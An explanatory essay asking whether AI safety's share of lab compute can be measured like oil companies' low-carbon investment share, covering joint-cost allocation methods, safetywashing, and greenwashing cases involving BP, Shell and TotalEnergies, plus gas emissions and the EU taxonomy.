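# Can safety's share of AI spending be measured the way green investment is?

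## What a spending share measures, and when costs cannot be divided

A spending share is the money, staff or compute (processing capacity, often counted in hours of chip use) that an organisation assigns to one purpose, divided by the total. Climate critics divide an oil company's investment in wind farms and other low-carbon business by its total investment, then compare the result with the company's advertising. They usually count capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as wells and turbines. A company that advertises its turbines while putting nearly all its capital into oil fields risks being accused of greenwashing, which means presenting itself as greener than the evidence supports.

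The same division applies to AI companies, with safety work corresponding to the wind farms and model development to the oil fields. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, proposes compute allocation as one of three measurements that would help the public follow AI development. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that by this measure about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety.

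A figure like 6% for safety's share of AI spending is hard to interpret, mostly because a good deal of safety work also produces a model that customers prefer. Training on human feedback is the usual example. Green investment is easier to separate from fossil fuel investment, because a wind farm produces no oil.

### Three assumptions

A spending share is informative if each dollar belongs to one category, the category tracks the outcome people care about, and a dollar buys a comparable amount of work inside and outside the category. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

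An oil company can fairly easily separate what it spends on a wind farm from what it spends on drilling, because the wind farm has its own site, contractors and invoices. AI safety work often has no separate site. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes safety and general capability as intertwined: a model that fits human preferences better may avoid hazardous behaviour, but it may also be far more capable, because people prefer intelligent assistants. The paper contrasts this with ordinary computing, where an engineer can usually tell a faster system from a more secure one. If speed and security were as hard to separate, a company could pass off a speed-up as security research.

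The second assumption causes problems even when spending is easy to classify. Suppose an oil company invests $1bn in wind and $9bn in oil one year, then $2bn and $10bn the next. Its low-carbon share rises from 10% to about 17%, but its oil investment also grows by 11%. The higher share should probably not reassure someone who cares about emissions. The link between spending and outcomes is even weaker in AI, since a lab can spend heavily on a safety method that turns out not to work.

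A spending share can fall even if the amount of work stays the same. If turbines halve in price, a company that put $100m of its $1,000m into wind can build the same wind farm for $50m, and its low-carbon share drops from 10% to about 5%. Similarly, Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Anthropic qualified its own compute figure by noting that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models. So 6% of research compute could support well over 6% of the researchers or projects. Safety's share of staff and its share of compute can therefore differ widely at the same company, even when both are measured correctly.

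The share also depends on the total used. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives an illustrative breakdown of a lab's compute: 64% for capability research, 4% for research with little or no effect on capability, 19% for serving customers, 4% for filters that check for misuse, and 7% for idle machines. If only the research with little or no effect on capability counts as safety, safety's share is 4% of all compute, or nearly 6% of research compute. Counting the misuse filters as safety too raises the share of all compute to 8%. A company could truthfully publish any of these three figures as safety's share of its compute.

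### What counts as safety research

Safety research is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, and capability research is work meant to make them able to do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Both definitions depend on purpose, which makes them easy to state but also easy to game, since one project can have both purposes and the company decides which to mention.

Some authors therefore define the categories by effect. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of how a lab divides its compute, Gan (2026) treats capability research as whatever advances the frontier and safety research as whatever builds knowledge that reduces later hazard. This separation is convenient for a model, but it also affects the results. Gan finds that committing to a constant share before anyone knows how effective safety work will be has little downside,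 unless safety work also advances capability. Such a definition is also a problem for accountants, because nobody can observe the later reduction in hazard when the money is spent.

Ren and colleagues want a stricter test, in which safety research must pursue goals that are empirically separable from general gains in capability. A safety method therefore has to improve safety more than simply building a bigger model would. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) had already applied a similar idea to single projects with a checklist. Researchers write down how their work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and whether it helps with goals on a long list that includes efficiency, reasoning, planning, helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions. But Ren and colleagues describe common tests of alignment (how well a system follows the goals of its operators) as tests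 of helpfulness or instruction-following, so a team could do what much of the field calls alignment and still have to report on the checklist that its work helps with capability goals.

Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing", modeled on "greenwashing", for a developer presenting work of this sort as safety research when it does no more for safety than for anything else. This can happen without anyone lying, because the team may sincerely believe that its project is about safety, and be partly right.

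### Joint costs and a worked example

Accountants have long called this kind of spending a joint cost, meaning one outlay that yields two products. A farmer who feeds a sheep gets wool and mutton from the same feed, and the feed bill doesn't list a separate amount for wool.

For such a bill, the incremental cost of a product is the extra the producer spends to get it, assuming the producer would have paid for the other product anyway. The stand-alone cost is what the product would cost by itself.

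Suppose an AI lab spends $1,000m a year on research: $30m on pure safety work, which does nothing for the product, $100m on a single project that makes models both safer and more useful, and $870m on pure capability research. The lab's managers estimate that the mixed project would have cost $60m if it had aimed only at safety, and $80m if it had aimed only at usefulness. There are at least four ways to calculate safety's share.

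- **Mixed work counts as capability.** Safety gets the $30m and nothing else. $30m ÷ $1,000m = 3%.
- **Incremental cost.** The lab would have paid $80m for usefulness anyway, so safety added $100m − $80m = $20m. With the pure safety work that makes $50m, or 5%.
- **Stand-alone cost.** Safety alone would have cost $60m. $30m + $60m = $90m, or 9%.
- **The whole project counts as safety.** $30m + $100m = $130m, or 13%.

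The highest share is more than four times the lowest, even though the lab, its projects and its spending are the same in all four cases.

The two middle rules are no more scientific than the outer two. When either is applied to both safety and usefulness, the amounts don't add up to what the lab spent. At incremental cost, usefulness added $100m − $60m = $40m and safety added $20m, which accounts for only $60m of a $100m project. At stand-alone cost, the two purposes come to $60m + $80m = $140m, which is $40m more than the lab spent. The lab saved that $40m by running one project instead of two. Neither purpose produced the saving alone, so no fact about the project determines which should get the credit, or which of the two rules a careful accountant should choose.

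The 5% and 9% figures come from the same method and differ only in the order in which the two purposes are listed. If usefulness comes first, it is charged its full $80m and safety is charged the remaining $20m, which gives 5%. If safety comes first, it is charged its full $60m and usefulness is charged the remaining $40m, which gives 9%.

### The case that every split is arbitrary

The accounting theorist Arthur L. Thomas made a general argument about this sort of case in two studies for the American Accounting Association, in 1969 and 1974. Callen (1977), in *Financial Cost Allocations*, summarises the argument before trying to answer it. When inputs interact to produce a result, no unique causal link connects each input to a part of the result, so any division is as justifiable as any other. Thomas called such divisions arbitrary and incorrigible, and by "incorrigible" he meant that no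 observation could verify or refute them.

Callen illustrates the point with depreciation, which spreads the cost of a long-lived asset over the years of its use. Project A costs $1,000 alone and project B $500, but a firm that does both pays $1,484 and also earns more than the two would earn apart. In the second year, the depreciation charge would be $367 for A alone and $215 for B alone, a total of $582, but the charge for both together is $561. A's part of the combined charge is therefore $367 if A is counted first and $346 if B is, and nothing in the firm's records favours either order.

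Thomas used the term "range of ambiguity" for how much the amount attributed to one recipient can vary with the choice of method. For the lab's mixed project, safety's part ranges from nothing to the full $100m, so the published share ranges from 3% to 13%. Ruling out the two extremes still leaves a range of 5% to 9%.

Callen replies that one can avoid an arbitrary choice of order by averaging over all of them. The Shapley value, a tool from game theory, averages the cost each project adds across every order in which the projects could have arrived, treating each order as equally likely. With two purposes, each purpose's allocation is the average of its stand-alone and incremental costs. In the depreciation example, this method allocates about $357 to A. In the lab's case, it allocates ($60m + $20m) ÷ 2 = $40m to safety and ($80m + $40m) ÷ 2 = $60m to usefulness. These add up to the full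 $100m, and safety's share of the research budget comes to 7%.

An average is not automatically fairer than the figures that went into it. Callen accepts that another formula by itself solves nothing, and defends this one with three axioms. First, a project that does not interact with the rest of the firm is charged only according to its own costs and revenues. Second, two projects that do not interact with each other get the same total charge whether the firm treats them together or separately. Third, projects with identical costs and revenues get identical charges. Callen cites a proof that only the Shapley value satisfies all three, so anyone who accepts the axioms has to accept the split. Billera and Heath (1982), in *Allocation of Shared Costs*, reach a similar result for goods that come out of a common process, where exactly one procedure has four properties they consider desirable.

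This only partly answers Thomas, because someone still has to choose the axioms that determine the split, and people can disagree about those too. Accountants do not seem to have considered the matter settled. In *Matching and incorrigibility*, Grinyer and Kouhy still call arbitrary allocation a long-standing and unresolved problem. *Allocations of joint and common costs*, a survey of the field, finds that a large and growing literature has had only a limited effect on how firms allocate costs.

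For AI, the Shapley value also has a practical problem that the 5% and 9% rules share, which is that they all need the cost of a project that nobody ran. If the lab's managers had estimated the usefulness-only version at $95m instead of $80m, safety's incremental cost would have fallen from $20m to $5m and its share from 5% to 3.5%. An outside auditor would struggle to tell which estimate was right. The 3% and 13% rules need only a list of projects and a decision about which ones are mixed, though even that is hard.

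### When a convention is good enough

An arbitrary rule can still be useful if everyone knows what it is for. The incremental figure, 5%, measures what the lab gave up for safety, while the stand-alone figure, 9%, measures how much safety work it got, priced as if bought separately. A critic who suspects a company of doing only the safety work that pays for itself should use the incremental figure, or the even stricter 3%.

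Most people who have recently written such a rule for AI companies have chosen a strict one. Larsen and Dean count compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also helps safety. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. But they want to slow AI development by limiting this compute, and they think the exact boundary matters little for that purpose as long as a company cannot get large capability gains from compute it has labelled as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026) reason similarly in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They would much rather count harmless work as capability than miss work that speeds up AI, because companies under a limit have a strong incentive to redescribe what they do. They point out that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does as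 capability, but they reject it partly because it would leave companies no room to spend the rest of their compute on safety.

Soni reports that in calculating its 6%, Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, and called its figures conservative for that reason. This rule is close to the 3% rule in the example, but as reported it covers only evenly balanced cases, and it is unclear who judges the balance.

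The strict rule can lower a lab's share even when its research stays the same. If the lab in the example folded its $30m of pure safety work into the mixed project, and the same people carried on with the same research, its share would fall from 3% to zero. A lab that wants to report a high share therefore has a reason to keep its safety staff away from the teams that build the product, even though they may belong with those teams. The generous rule probably has a worse fault, because it lets a lab raise its share without changing anything it does. If the lab found some safety benefit in another $300m of its capability research, which should not be difficult, it could report a share of 43%.

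## The low-carbon share of oil companies' investment

Critics of oil companies rarely have to choose between such rules, because an oil field and a wind farm have separate budgets. Outsiders can also measure each one's output, in barrels a day or megawatts of generating capacity. People argue about what counts as low-carbon and how large its share should be, but seldom about which project an expense belongs to.

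### What the critics counted

Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022), in *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, compared what the four companies said, promised and spent between 2009 and 2020. They counted 39 keywords, such as "climate" and "renewable", in the companies' annual reports and adjusted for each report's length. They also scored each company every year on 25 indicators, 14 for pledges and disclosures and 11 for concrete actions. A company got +1 for a step towards clean energy, −1 for a step that contradicted it, and 0 if its documents showed neither. The researchers took oil and gas investment, earnings, production and reserves from the annual reports, but had to use outside data for clean energy because no company published those figures consistently.

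The talk grew most at the two European companies. Shell's mentions of low-carbon energy rose from 59 to 503, and BP's use of words about transition rose from 50 to 418. Pledges also increased, especially after 2016, but in most years all four companies scored much lower on action than on pledges. Chevron and ExxonMobil never scored above zero on action.

The four companies invested little in clean energy. From 2010 to the third quarter of 2018, it made up a little over 2% of BP's capital expenditure, 1.33% of Shell's, and 0.22% and 0.23% of the two American companies'. Li and colleagues cite an industry average of around 0.5% to 0.8% between 2015 and 2019 from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy spending. They conclude that accusations of greenwashing appear well-founded.

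Because wind and solar farms produce electricity, the researchers could check the spending against the output. BP had the largest renewable capacity of the four, about 2,000 megawatts, which the researchers equate to around two large gas-fired power plants. ExxonMobil generated no clean electricity. Spending and output both put the European companies ahead and show that the clean energy business was very small, so the result doesn't depend much on accounting choices. AI safety research has no obvious measure of output that could be used to check spending in the same way.

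The share was a poorer guide to how much oil and gas a company produced. ExxonMobil, which spent almost nothing on clean energy, was the only one of the four whose combined output fell consistently, from the equivalent of about 4.5 million barrels of oil a day in 2011 to about 3.8 million in 2020. BP and Shell, with much higher shares, increased their output. Li and colleagues attribute the declines in oil production to low prices, not climate strategy. A low share is good evidence that a company is building little clean energy, but assessing its emissions also requires production figures.

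InfluenceMap, a think tank, compared investment with advertising more directly in *Big Oil's 'Low Carbon' Investments and Lobbying* (2022). It collected 3,421 public messages that BP, Shell, Chevron, ExxonMobil and TotalEnergies put out in 2021, including press releases, speeches and social media posts. It found that 60% contained at least one green claim and 23% promoted oil and gas. It expected the companies to spend an average of 12% of their 2022 capital expenditure on low-carbon activities, based on their own disclosures. Shell had the widest gap, with green claims in 70% of its messages.

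The gap between 60% and 12% is striking, but it is unclear how large the gap would be for an honest company. The 60% is a share of messages and the 12% is a share of dollars, and a company might reasonably advertise a new business more than an old one that everybody knows about. It could also close the gap by posting less about the new business, without building anything. The 12% is more useful by itself, since it means that about 88% of the money was going elsewhere while the companies presented themselves as part of the energy transition.

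### The figures up to 2026

BP's plans have changed a lot since Li and colleagues collected their data. In 2020, the company pledged to cut oil and gas output by 40% from its 2019 level by 2030, according to the trade publication ESG Dive. It spent $750m on low-carbon business that year, according to Li and colleagues, and aimed for $3–4bn a year by 2025 and $5bn by 2030. *Analysis of the Fossil Fuel Industry's Legislative Lobbying and Capital Expenditures* (2021), a memo by the majority staff of the US House Oversight Committee, puts alternative energy at roughly 5% of BP's 2020 capital expenditure, a figure that included natural gas.

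In February 2025 BP raised its 2030 oil and gas production target from 2 million barrels of oil equivalent a day to 2.3–2.5 million, and planned total capital expenditure of $13–15bn a year through 2027, according to Argus Media's *BP raises oil and gas output goal in strategy reset* (2025). Of that total, BP cut spending on its "transition businesses" to $1.5–2bn a year, more than $5bn below its earlier guidance, and raised spending on oil and gas to about $10bn, according to Edison Group's investment research piece *What the changing global energy system means for companies like bp*.

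BP's planned transition share is therefore between 10% and 15%. The earlier guidance must have been above $6.5bn a year. Vox Markets' comparison with 2024 implies total capital expenditure of about $16bn that year, so the old plan was at least 40% of that total.

BP defended the cut by saying that it was moving capital to its "highest-returning businesses", in the words of Murray Auchincloss, then its chief executive. The Energyst's *bp slashes low carbon investment by £5bn* also quotes him as saying, "Our optimism for a fast transition was misplaced". Li and colleagues had already accepted part of this argument. They noted that large renewable projects generally earn the oil majors less than their core business and require them to compete with specialists. BP may well be right about the profits, which would explain why the low-carbon share is low, but it doesn't dispute the figure. If anything,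 its explanation supports the critics' suspicion that the green business would last only while it was profitable.

The retreat has continued. BP wrote down about $4bn of assets in the last quarter of 2025, which Edison Group places mainly in the gas and low-carbon segment. Meg O'Neill became chief executive in April 2026 and by June was eliminating the "low carbon energy" business unit, as Blum (2026) reported for Fortune. In July, she called for tighter capital spending as the company refocused on oil and gas, according to The Irish Times' *BP CEO says company must sharpen financial discipline* (2026). Closing the unit may also make the low-carbon share harder to calculate, because low-carbon spending is easy to count while it has its own division, and a company can remove that division by reorganising.

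Shell gave its low-carbon share for 2023 as 23%, which is higher than BP's current plan implies. The figure appeared in the on-screen text of a British advert, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK's advertising regulator, reproduced that text when it dealt with complaints. The available figures do not form a consistent series, because they cover different companies and mix past spending with plans.

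| Company | Period | Low-carbon share | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil | 2010–2018 | 0.22% | Past spending (House Oversight Committee) |
| Shell | 2010–2018 | 1.33% | Past spending (Li and colleagues) |
| BP | 2010–2018 | 2.3% | Past spending (House Oversight Committee) |
| Oil industry average | 2015–2019 | 0.5–0.8% | IEA figure, cited by Li and colleagues |
| BP | 2020 | about 5% | Past spending, with natural gas (House Oversight Committee) |
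| Five largest Western companies | 2022 | 12% | Forecast (InfluenceMap) |
| Shell | 2023 | 23% | Shell's own advert (ASA) |
| BP | 2025–2027 | 10–15% | Plan, from Edison Group and Argus Media |

In *World Energy Investment 2026*, the IEA expects energy investment worldwide to total $3.4 trillion in 2026. It expects about $2.2 trillion, or 65%, to go to a broad group including renewables, nuclear power, grids, storage and efficiency, and the other $1.2 trillion to go to oil, gas and coal. It would hardly be fair to expect an oil company to match that 65%, but the figure shows that a low share at an oil company no longer reflects a general shortage of clean energy projects. According to the IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans*, oil investment will probably fall for a third year running, to below $500 billion, despite higher prices. BP is therefore increasing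 its oil and gas budget at a time when the world is spending less on oil.

### In Congress

On 28 October 2021 the House Oversight Committee questioned the heads of the oil industry about climate disinformation. Its staff memo of the same date gives investment shares for ExxonMobil and BP but relies mostly on lobbying records. From 2015 to 2021, BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil, Shell and their trade association reported 4,597 instances of lobbying on legislation. Eight of these, or 0.17%, concerned the Paris Agreement, which all four companies said they supported. Much like a share of spending, this share of lobbying can be used to compare what companies say they support with what they do.

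The memo took its investment figures from a paper by Dario Kenner and Richard Heede. These figures agree so closely with those of Li and colleagues, for nearly the same years, that both sets probably come from the same data and should not count as two independent findings. The committee used the memo's figures as supporting evidence that the companies exaggerated their efforts. Five days later, in *Notice of Intent to Issue Subpoenas to Fossil Fuel Entities* (Maloney, 2021), its chairwoman announced subpoenas to the four companies and two business associations, citing the industry's alleged campaign of disinformation. The investigation led to a joint staff report with the Senate Budget Committee in 2024.

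### Before the advertising regulator

The ASA came closer to judging adverts by the low-carbon share itself. The campaign group Adfree Cities complained about three Shell adverts for low-carbon products, including a YouTube video titled "The UK is READY For Cleaner Energy". On 7 June 2023 the regulator banned the adverts in that form. The Climate Litigation Database's *ASA Ruling on Shell UK Ltd (following a complaint by Adfree Cities)* reports that the ASA told Shell not to exaggerate or leave out material information about the proportion of its business that was lower-carbon. The ASA reasoned that consumers wanted to find companies making real progress, but were unlikely to know the "overall balance" of any company's activities.

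In a statement quoted by Hart Energy, Shell replied that people already know it produces oil and gas, and that they must hear about the alternatives for the transition to happen. Most people surely know that Shell sells petrol, but fewer could say whether 2% or 40% of its investment goes to clean energy, and the adverts didn't help them find out.

The regulator found that oil and gas made up the "vast majority" of Shell's operations, according to Morningstar's *ASA Bans 'Misleading' Shell Adverts* (2023), and did not need a precise percentage to reach its decision. It ruled against Repsol and Petronas on similar grounds the same day. The Independent reports that in the Repsol ruling the ASA cited carbon emissions of 171 million tonnes in 2021, production of about 600,000 barrels a day and 40,660 acres of oil and gas interests. The ASA inferred the balance of Repsol's business mostly from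 physical quantities, which an oil company cannot easily relabel.

Shell's later advert, which included the 23% figure, looks like an attempt to supply the missing information. It said that 68% of the company's 2023 investment went to oil and gas and 9% to non-energy products. The ASA still received 75 complaints, including objections from Adfree Cities and Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank, that the advert gave a misleading impression of Shell's environmental impact. Shell also said that 23% of its investments "included low-carbon energy solutions", which leaves open whether all of that 23% went to low-carbon energy.

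### The Paris judgment and the argument from demand

Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial* (2025) describes the case against TotalEnergies as the first in which a court held a major oil and gas company to account for greenwashing its climate strategy. Greenpeace France and two other associations challenged 44 messages. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2025), a civil court, found three of them misleading, all from the website where the company's French subsidiary sells electricity and gas. Those three messages presented the group as aiming for carbon neutrality by 2050 or as a major player in the energy transition.

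On these messages, the court held that a consumer would understand "carbon neutrality" in the sense of the Paris Agreement, and that the scientific work behind that goal calls for less fossil fuel production. TotalEnergies had its own scenario, in which investment in oil and gas continued, and had not told consumers this. The court's reasoning did not use any spending share, so a company that spent 40% of its budget on wind could still lose if it kept investing in new oil fields without telling consumers.

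TotalEnergies argued that new oil projects were necessary to meet existing demand, keep prices acceptable and give people time to change how they use energy. It also argued that private companies are not bound to any single path to carbon neutrality. The court said its role was to judge whether the advert misled readers, not whether the company's scenario was true. ExxonMobil, as quoted by Li and colleagues, has made a stronger version of the argument from demand, saying that if one company produces less, another will produce more. If that is right, we can learn little about world emissions from one company's low-carbon share. But the argument is about what an oil company should do, and it doesn't justify advertising that the company does something else.

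The judgment was narrower than the associations wanted. The court rejected their complaints about natural gas and biofuels because the messages had no direct link to selling energy to consumers, so it did not decide whether the messages were accurate. It applied the same test to several messages about carbon neutrality.

The court did take account of a 2024 EU directive that comes closer to covering spending. Under the directive, a company that advertises its future environmental performance will need a detailed and realistic plan, with measurable targets and supporting elements "such as the allocation of resources". An independent expert must check the plan regularly, and consumers must have access to the findings. A company could use its spending share as part of the evidence for such a claim, though the directive sets no minimum share.

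### Acquisitions, forecasts and loose categories

Even with separate assets, a takeover can change the share for reasons that have little to do with climate policy. Suppose a company puts $1bn of its $10bn budget into wind, then also buys a rival oil producer for $10bn. Its low-carbon share drops from 10% to 5%, although neither company has drilled an extra well. Buying existing wind farms would likewise raise the share without adding any wind capacity. Li and colleagues attribute a rise between 2014 and 2016 in the oil and gas share of Shell's capital expenditure, which was otherwise falling, to its purchase of BG Group, a British oil and gas company. The IEA avoids the problem by leaving mergers and acquisitions out of its investment totals, according to its *Tracking energy investment*. It also leaves out research and development, so its totals don't match company accounts.

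Forecasts are a bigger worry, because companies can change their plans without penalty. Shell pledged to invest $1–2bn a year in renewables from 2018 to 2020, but disclosed a figure only for 2020, when it spent $0.9bn, less than the bottom of the range. BP dropped its guidance of more than $6.5bn a year at the reset. Anyone who had calculated BP's share from that guidance would have counted several times what it now plans to spend. Figures for actual spending are harder to find. Over the twelve years that Li and colleagues studied, BP published annual clean energy figures for seven and Shell for three, while Chevron and ExxonMobil published none.

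The categories may be the weakest part. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the clean energy figures covered research, business development or energy production, and they ask each company to define "renewables", "low-carbon" and "clean energy". BP's category, which it has called "transition growth", is broader than any of these terms suggests. Vox Markets lists biogas, biofuels, electric car charging, hydrogen and carbon capture among BP's transition businesses. Some of these replace fossil fuels directly, but the emissions from charging a car depend on how the electricity is generated. InfluenceMap found that Shell and TotalEnergies also counted some natural gas investment as low-carbon, so its 12% average probably overstates the share that the five companies planned to spend on zero-emission technology.

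## Natural gas counted as low-carbon investment

Shell and TotalEnergies had a reason to count some natural gas as low-carbon, even though it is a fossil fuel. Burning gas emits about half as much carbon dioxide as burning coal for the same energy, so a country can cut its emissions quickly by replacing coal plants with gas plants. Scientific American reports that the US Energy Department credits the switch from coal to gas with roughly two-thirds of the fall in the country's power plant emissions between 2005 and 2018.

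A gas plant's cost is as easy to work out as a wind farm's, but people disagree about whether to count it as low-carbon spending. If a company spends $1bn of a $10bn budget on wind and $2bn on gas plants, its low-carbon share is 10% without the gas and 30% with it.

### The same plant with two labels

*Evaluating net life-cycle greenhouse gas emissions intensities from gas and coal* (Gordon, Reuland and colleagues, 2023) collects earlier estimates of life-cycle emissions, which run from extracting the fuel to burning it. The median for a kilowatt-hour of electricity was 980 grams for coal and 501 for gas, with other greenhouse gases converted into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Global Witness' *Complaint requesting an investigation into apparent greenwashing by Shell plc* (2023) cites medians of 46 and 22 grams for two kinds of solar power, from the Intergovernmental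 Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body.

Suppose a new gas plant generates 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which causes 500,000 tonnes of emissions. If it replaces a coal plant, it saves 500,000 tonnes, because the coal plant would have caused 1,000,000. If it is built instead of a solar farm, it adds 450,000 tonnes, because the solar farm would have caused only 50,000. The plant and its cost are the same in both cases, so to label the investment, someone has to decide what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe.

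In practice a gas plant probably displaces some of each. With these figures, it lowers emissions only if coal would have supplied at least 47% of the electricity it displaces.

The answer can also change over the decades that a power plant runs. Suppose the gas plant runs for 30 years, and that without it the coal plant would have run for another ten years before a solar farm replaced it. The gas plant saves 5 million tonnes in its first ten years and adds 9 million in the next twenty, so it raises emissions by 4 million tonnes. It would break even if the coal plant would otherwise have run for about another 14 years. The owner could close the gas plant early, but has a strong reason not to, because closing it would mean losing part of the investment. A company that calls the plant low-carbon on the day it opens is therefore relying on a forecast of coal closures and solar prices.

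AI safety work can raise the same problem. If a safety method lets a lab release a model it would otherwise have held back, the effect on risk depends on whether people would have used a more dangerous model or no model at all without that release.

### Methane leaks

Natural gas is mostly methane, which warms the planet 84 to 87 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over 20 years, according to the IEA figures that Global Witness cites. Gas that leaks from wells, compressors and pipelines therefore reduces its advantage over coal. If a plant burns 140 grams of gas per kilowatt-hour and another 1.4 grams, about 1%, leaks on the way, the leak adds roughly 120 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. A 4% leak adds nearly 500 grams, which is about the whole gap between gas and coal. These estimates are rough because the median for gas already includes some leakage and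 coal mines leak methane too.

Gordon and colleagues did the calculation more carefully, using a standard IPCC figure for leaks from coal mines. They found that gas loses its advantage over coal at a leakage rate of 4.7% if warming is measured over 20 years, or 7.6% over 100 years. Gas does better over the longer period because methane lasts only about a decade in the atmosphere, while carbon dioxide stays for centuries. Farquharson et al. (2017) compared power plants and found that gas with 4% leakage had a similar effect to coal over 20 years, but gas with 5% leakage still did better than coal over 100 years.

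| Estimate | Break-even leakage, 20 years | Break-even leakage, 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues, per unit of energy | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Gordon and colleagues, counting coal's sulphur | 1% | 3.3% |
| Earlier studies of electricity, cited by Gordon and colleagues | 2–5% | up to 9% |
| Farquharson et al., electricity | about 4% | above 5% |

Whether gas is labeled low-carbon can depend entirely on the time horizon. Gordon and colleagues' main estimate is that gas with a 6% leakage rate is worse for the climate than coal over 20 years but better over 100. Scientific evidence can't settle which horizon to use, because the choice depends on how much someone cares about warming in the next two decades compared with later. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Gas Bridge Revisited* defends gas partly by arguing that leaks matter less over longer horizons.

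The estimates that include sulphur are lower because burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which forms particles that mask some of the warming. In one 20-year scenario with no methane from coal mines, a leak rate of only 0.2% made gas as bad for the climate as coal. But this would be a strange reason to prefer coal, since the same pollution does significant damage to people's health.

The gas industry disputes the main estimate too. The American Gas Association's *Evaluating net life-cycle greenhouse gas emissions intensities from gas and coal*, a response with the same title as the study, objects that the researchers ignored how efficiently customers use each fuel, and that gas generally does better on this. The point is fair for industrial uses but probably less important for power plants. Studies that compare the fuels per unit of electricity account for the plant's efficiency, and they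 still put the 20-year break-even at 2–5%.

The association also argues that real leakage is far below the break-even rates. That may be true on average, but Gordon and colleagues cite aerial surveys of American oil and gas basins that found rates from 0.65% to 66.2%, so an average is a poor guide to how much leaked from the gas a particular plant burns. Europe may have to wait longer for better information, because the Swedish trade magazine Miljö & Utveckling's *11 nyheter på EU:s hållbarhetsagenda* reports a provisional deal to delay methane monitoring rules for imported oil, gas and coal from January 2027 to January 2029.

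### Shell's "Renewables and Energy Solutions"

Investors faced a simpler version of the problem at Shell, which reported gas and renewables as one figure. Its "Renewables and Energy Solutions" segment includes wind and solar power, but also the marketing and trading of pipeline gas, electricity trading, hydrogen, carbon credits and carbon capture. The segment made up 12% of Shell's capital expenditure in 2021, or $2.4bn of $19.7bn, according to its annual report. On 1 February 2023 Global Witness, a campaign group that owns Shell shares, asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies' disclosures, to investigate whether Shell was misleading investors.

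Global Witness put the share that went to wind and solar at 1.5%, an eighth of the reported figure. It based this on the $288m of sustainable investments that Shell listed elsewhere in the same annual report, as EU law requires. The $288m covered solar and wind power, and the installation and repair of renewable technology. Shell complained in the report that the EU's method gave an incomplete picture because it left out trading, joint ventures and spending on early-stage businesses.

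The complaint shows that 12% was a poor measure of renewable investment, but it doesn't establish that 1.5% was the right one. The $288m leaves about $2.1bn of the segment's spending unexplained. Some of that must have gone to gas, and some may have gone to wind farms that Shell owned jointly with others. The strongest part of the complaint is that Shell had not published a breakdown, so Global Witness could not divide up the spending. BP reported gas and low-carbon energy separately in 2021, at $3.18bn and $1.56bn.

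The segment's name confused people. Global Witness quotes a New York Times article that described Shell's plan to spend $2–3bn a year on the segment as spending on "renewable energy like wind and solar as well as clean power facilities". Some critics of the oil industry may have made a similar mistake. Energy Monitor reports an estimate by the campaign group Reclaim Finance that Shell put 14% of its 2022 capital expenditure into renewables. The whole segment, including gas, received 13.7% in the first nine months of that year, so Reclaim Finance probably counted all of it.

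Global Witness also cited international accounting standards, which require a company to report its business to investors in much the same segments its managers use. Shell had put one executive in charge of renewable generation and another in charge of a portfolio dominated by gas and trading, which suggested that it managed the two businesses separately despite reporting them together. Shell replied that its disclosures were "fully compliant" with the SEC's requirements, according to Hart Energy. The SEC declined to comment, reported Insurance Journal (2023), which noted that the regulator can decide not to pursue a complaint. No public finding for or against Shell seems to have followed.

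Even the wind power was partly tied to the oil business. Global Witness says Shell planned to use at least a quarter of the electricity from a new Dutch wind farm to make hydrogen for a refinery that produces petrol, diesel and jet fuel. Companies make most hydrogen from fossil fuels, so using wind power instead could well cut emissions, but it would also help Shell go on selling petrol.

### The European Union's green taxonomy

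The EU has tried to settle such questions by law. Its 2020 taxonomy lists activities that count as environmentally sustainable and sets conditions for each. In 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive, added some gas and nuclear plants through Delegated Regulation 2022/1214.

Under that regulation, a gas-fired power plant qualifies if its life-cycle emissions are below 100 grams per kilowatt-hour, a fifth of the median for gas. An ordinary plant cannot meet that limit without capturing its carbon or burning a cleaner fuel.

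Plants that get a construction permit by the end of 2030 have an easier option. They can qualify if their direct emissions are below 270 grams per kilowatt-hour, or if their emissions average no more than 550 kilograms a year per kilowatt of capacity over 20 years. A plant with higher emissions per kilowatt-hour can meet the second limit by running less. For example, a plant that burns 140 grams of gas per kilowatt-hour emits about 385 grams of carbon dioxide directly, so it fails the 270-gram test. But it can stay within the 550 kilograms by running for about 1,400 hours a year, or 16% of the time. It can also run more in its early years if it emits less later.

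The law sets further conditions for these plants, which resemble the coal and solar example. Each plant must replace one that burns coal, oil or another solid or liquid fossil fuel, exceed the old plant's capacity by no more than 15%, and cut emissions by at least 55% over the new plant's lifetime. The developer must show that renewables could not supply the same power. The plant must also switch completely to renewable or low-carbon gas by the end of 2035. In the round-number example, replacing coal with gas cuts emissions by 50%, so even that favourable case would miss the 55% target if the plant burned only natural gas.

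The rules are much stricter than the slogan "Europe calls gas green" suggests. Their weakness is the switch to cleaner gas by 2035, because a company can report the investment as sustainable years before anyone knows whether there will be enough cleaner gas.

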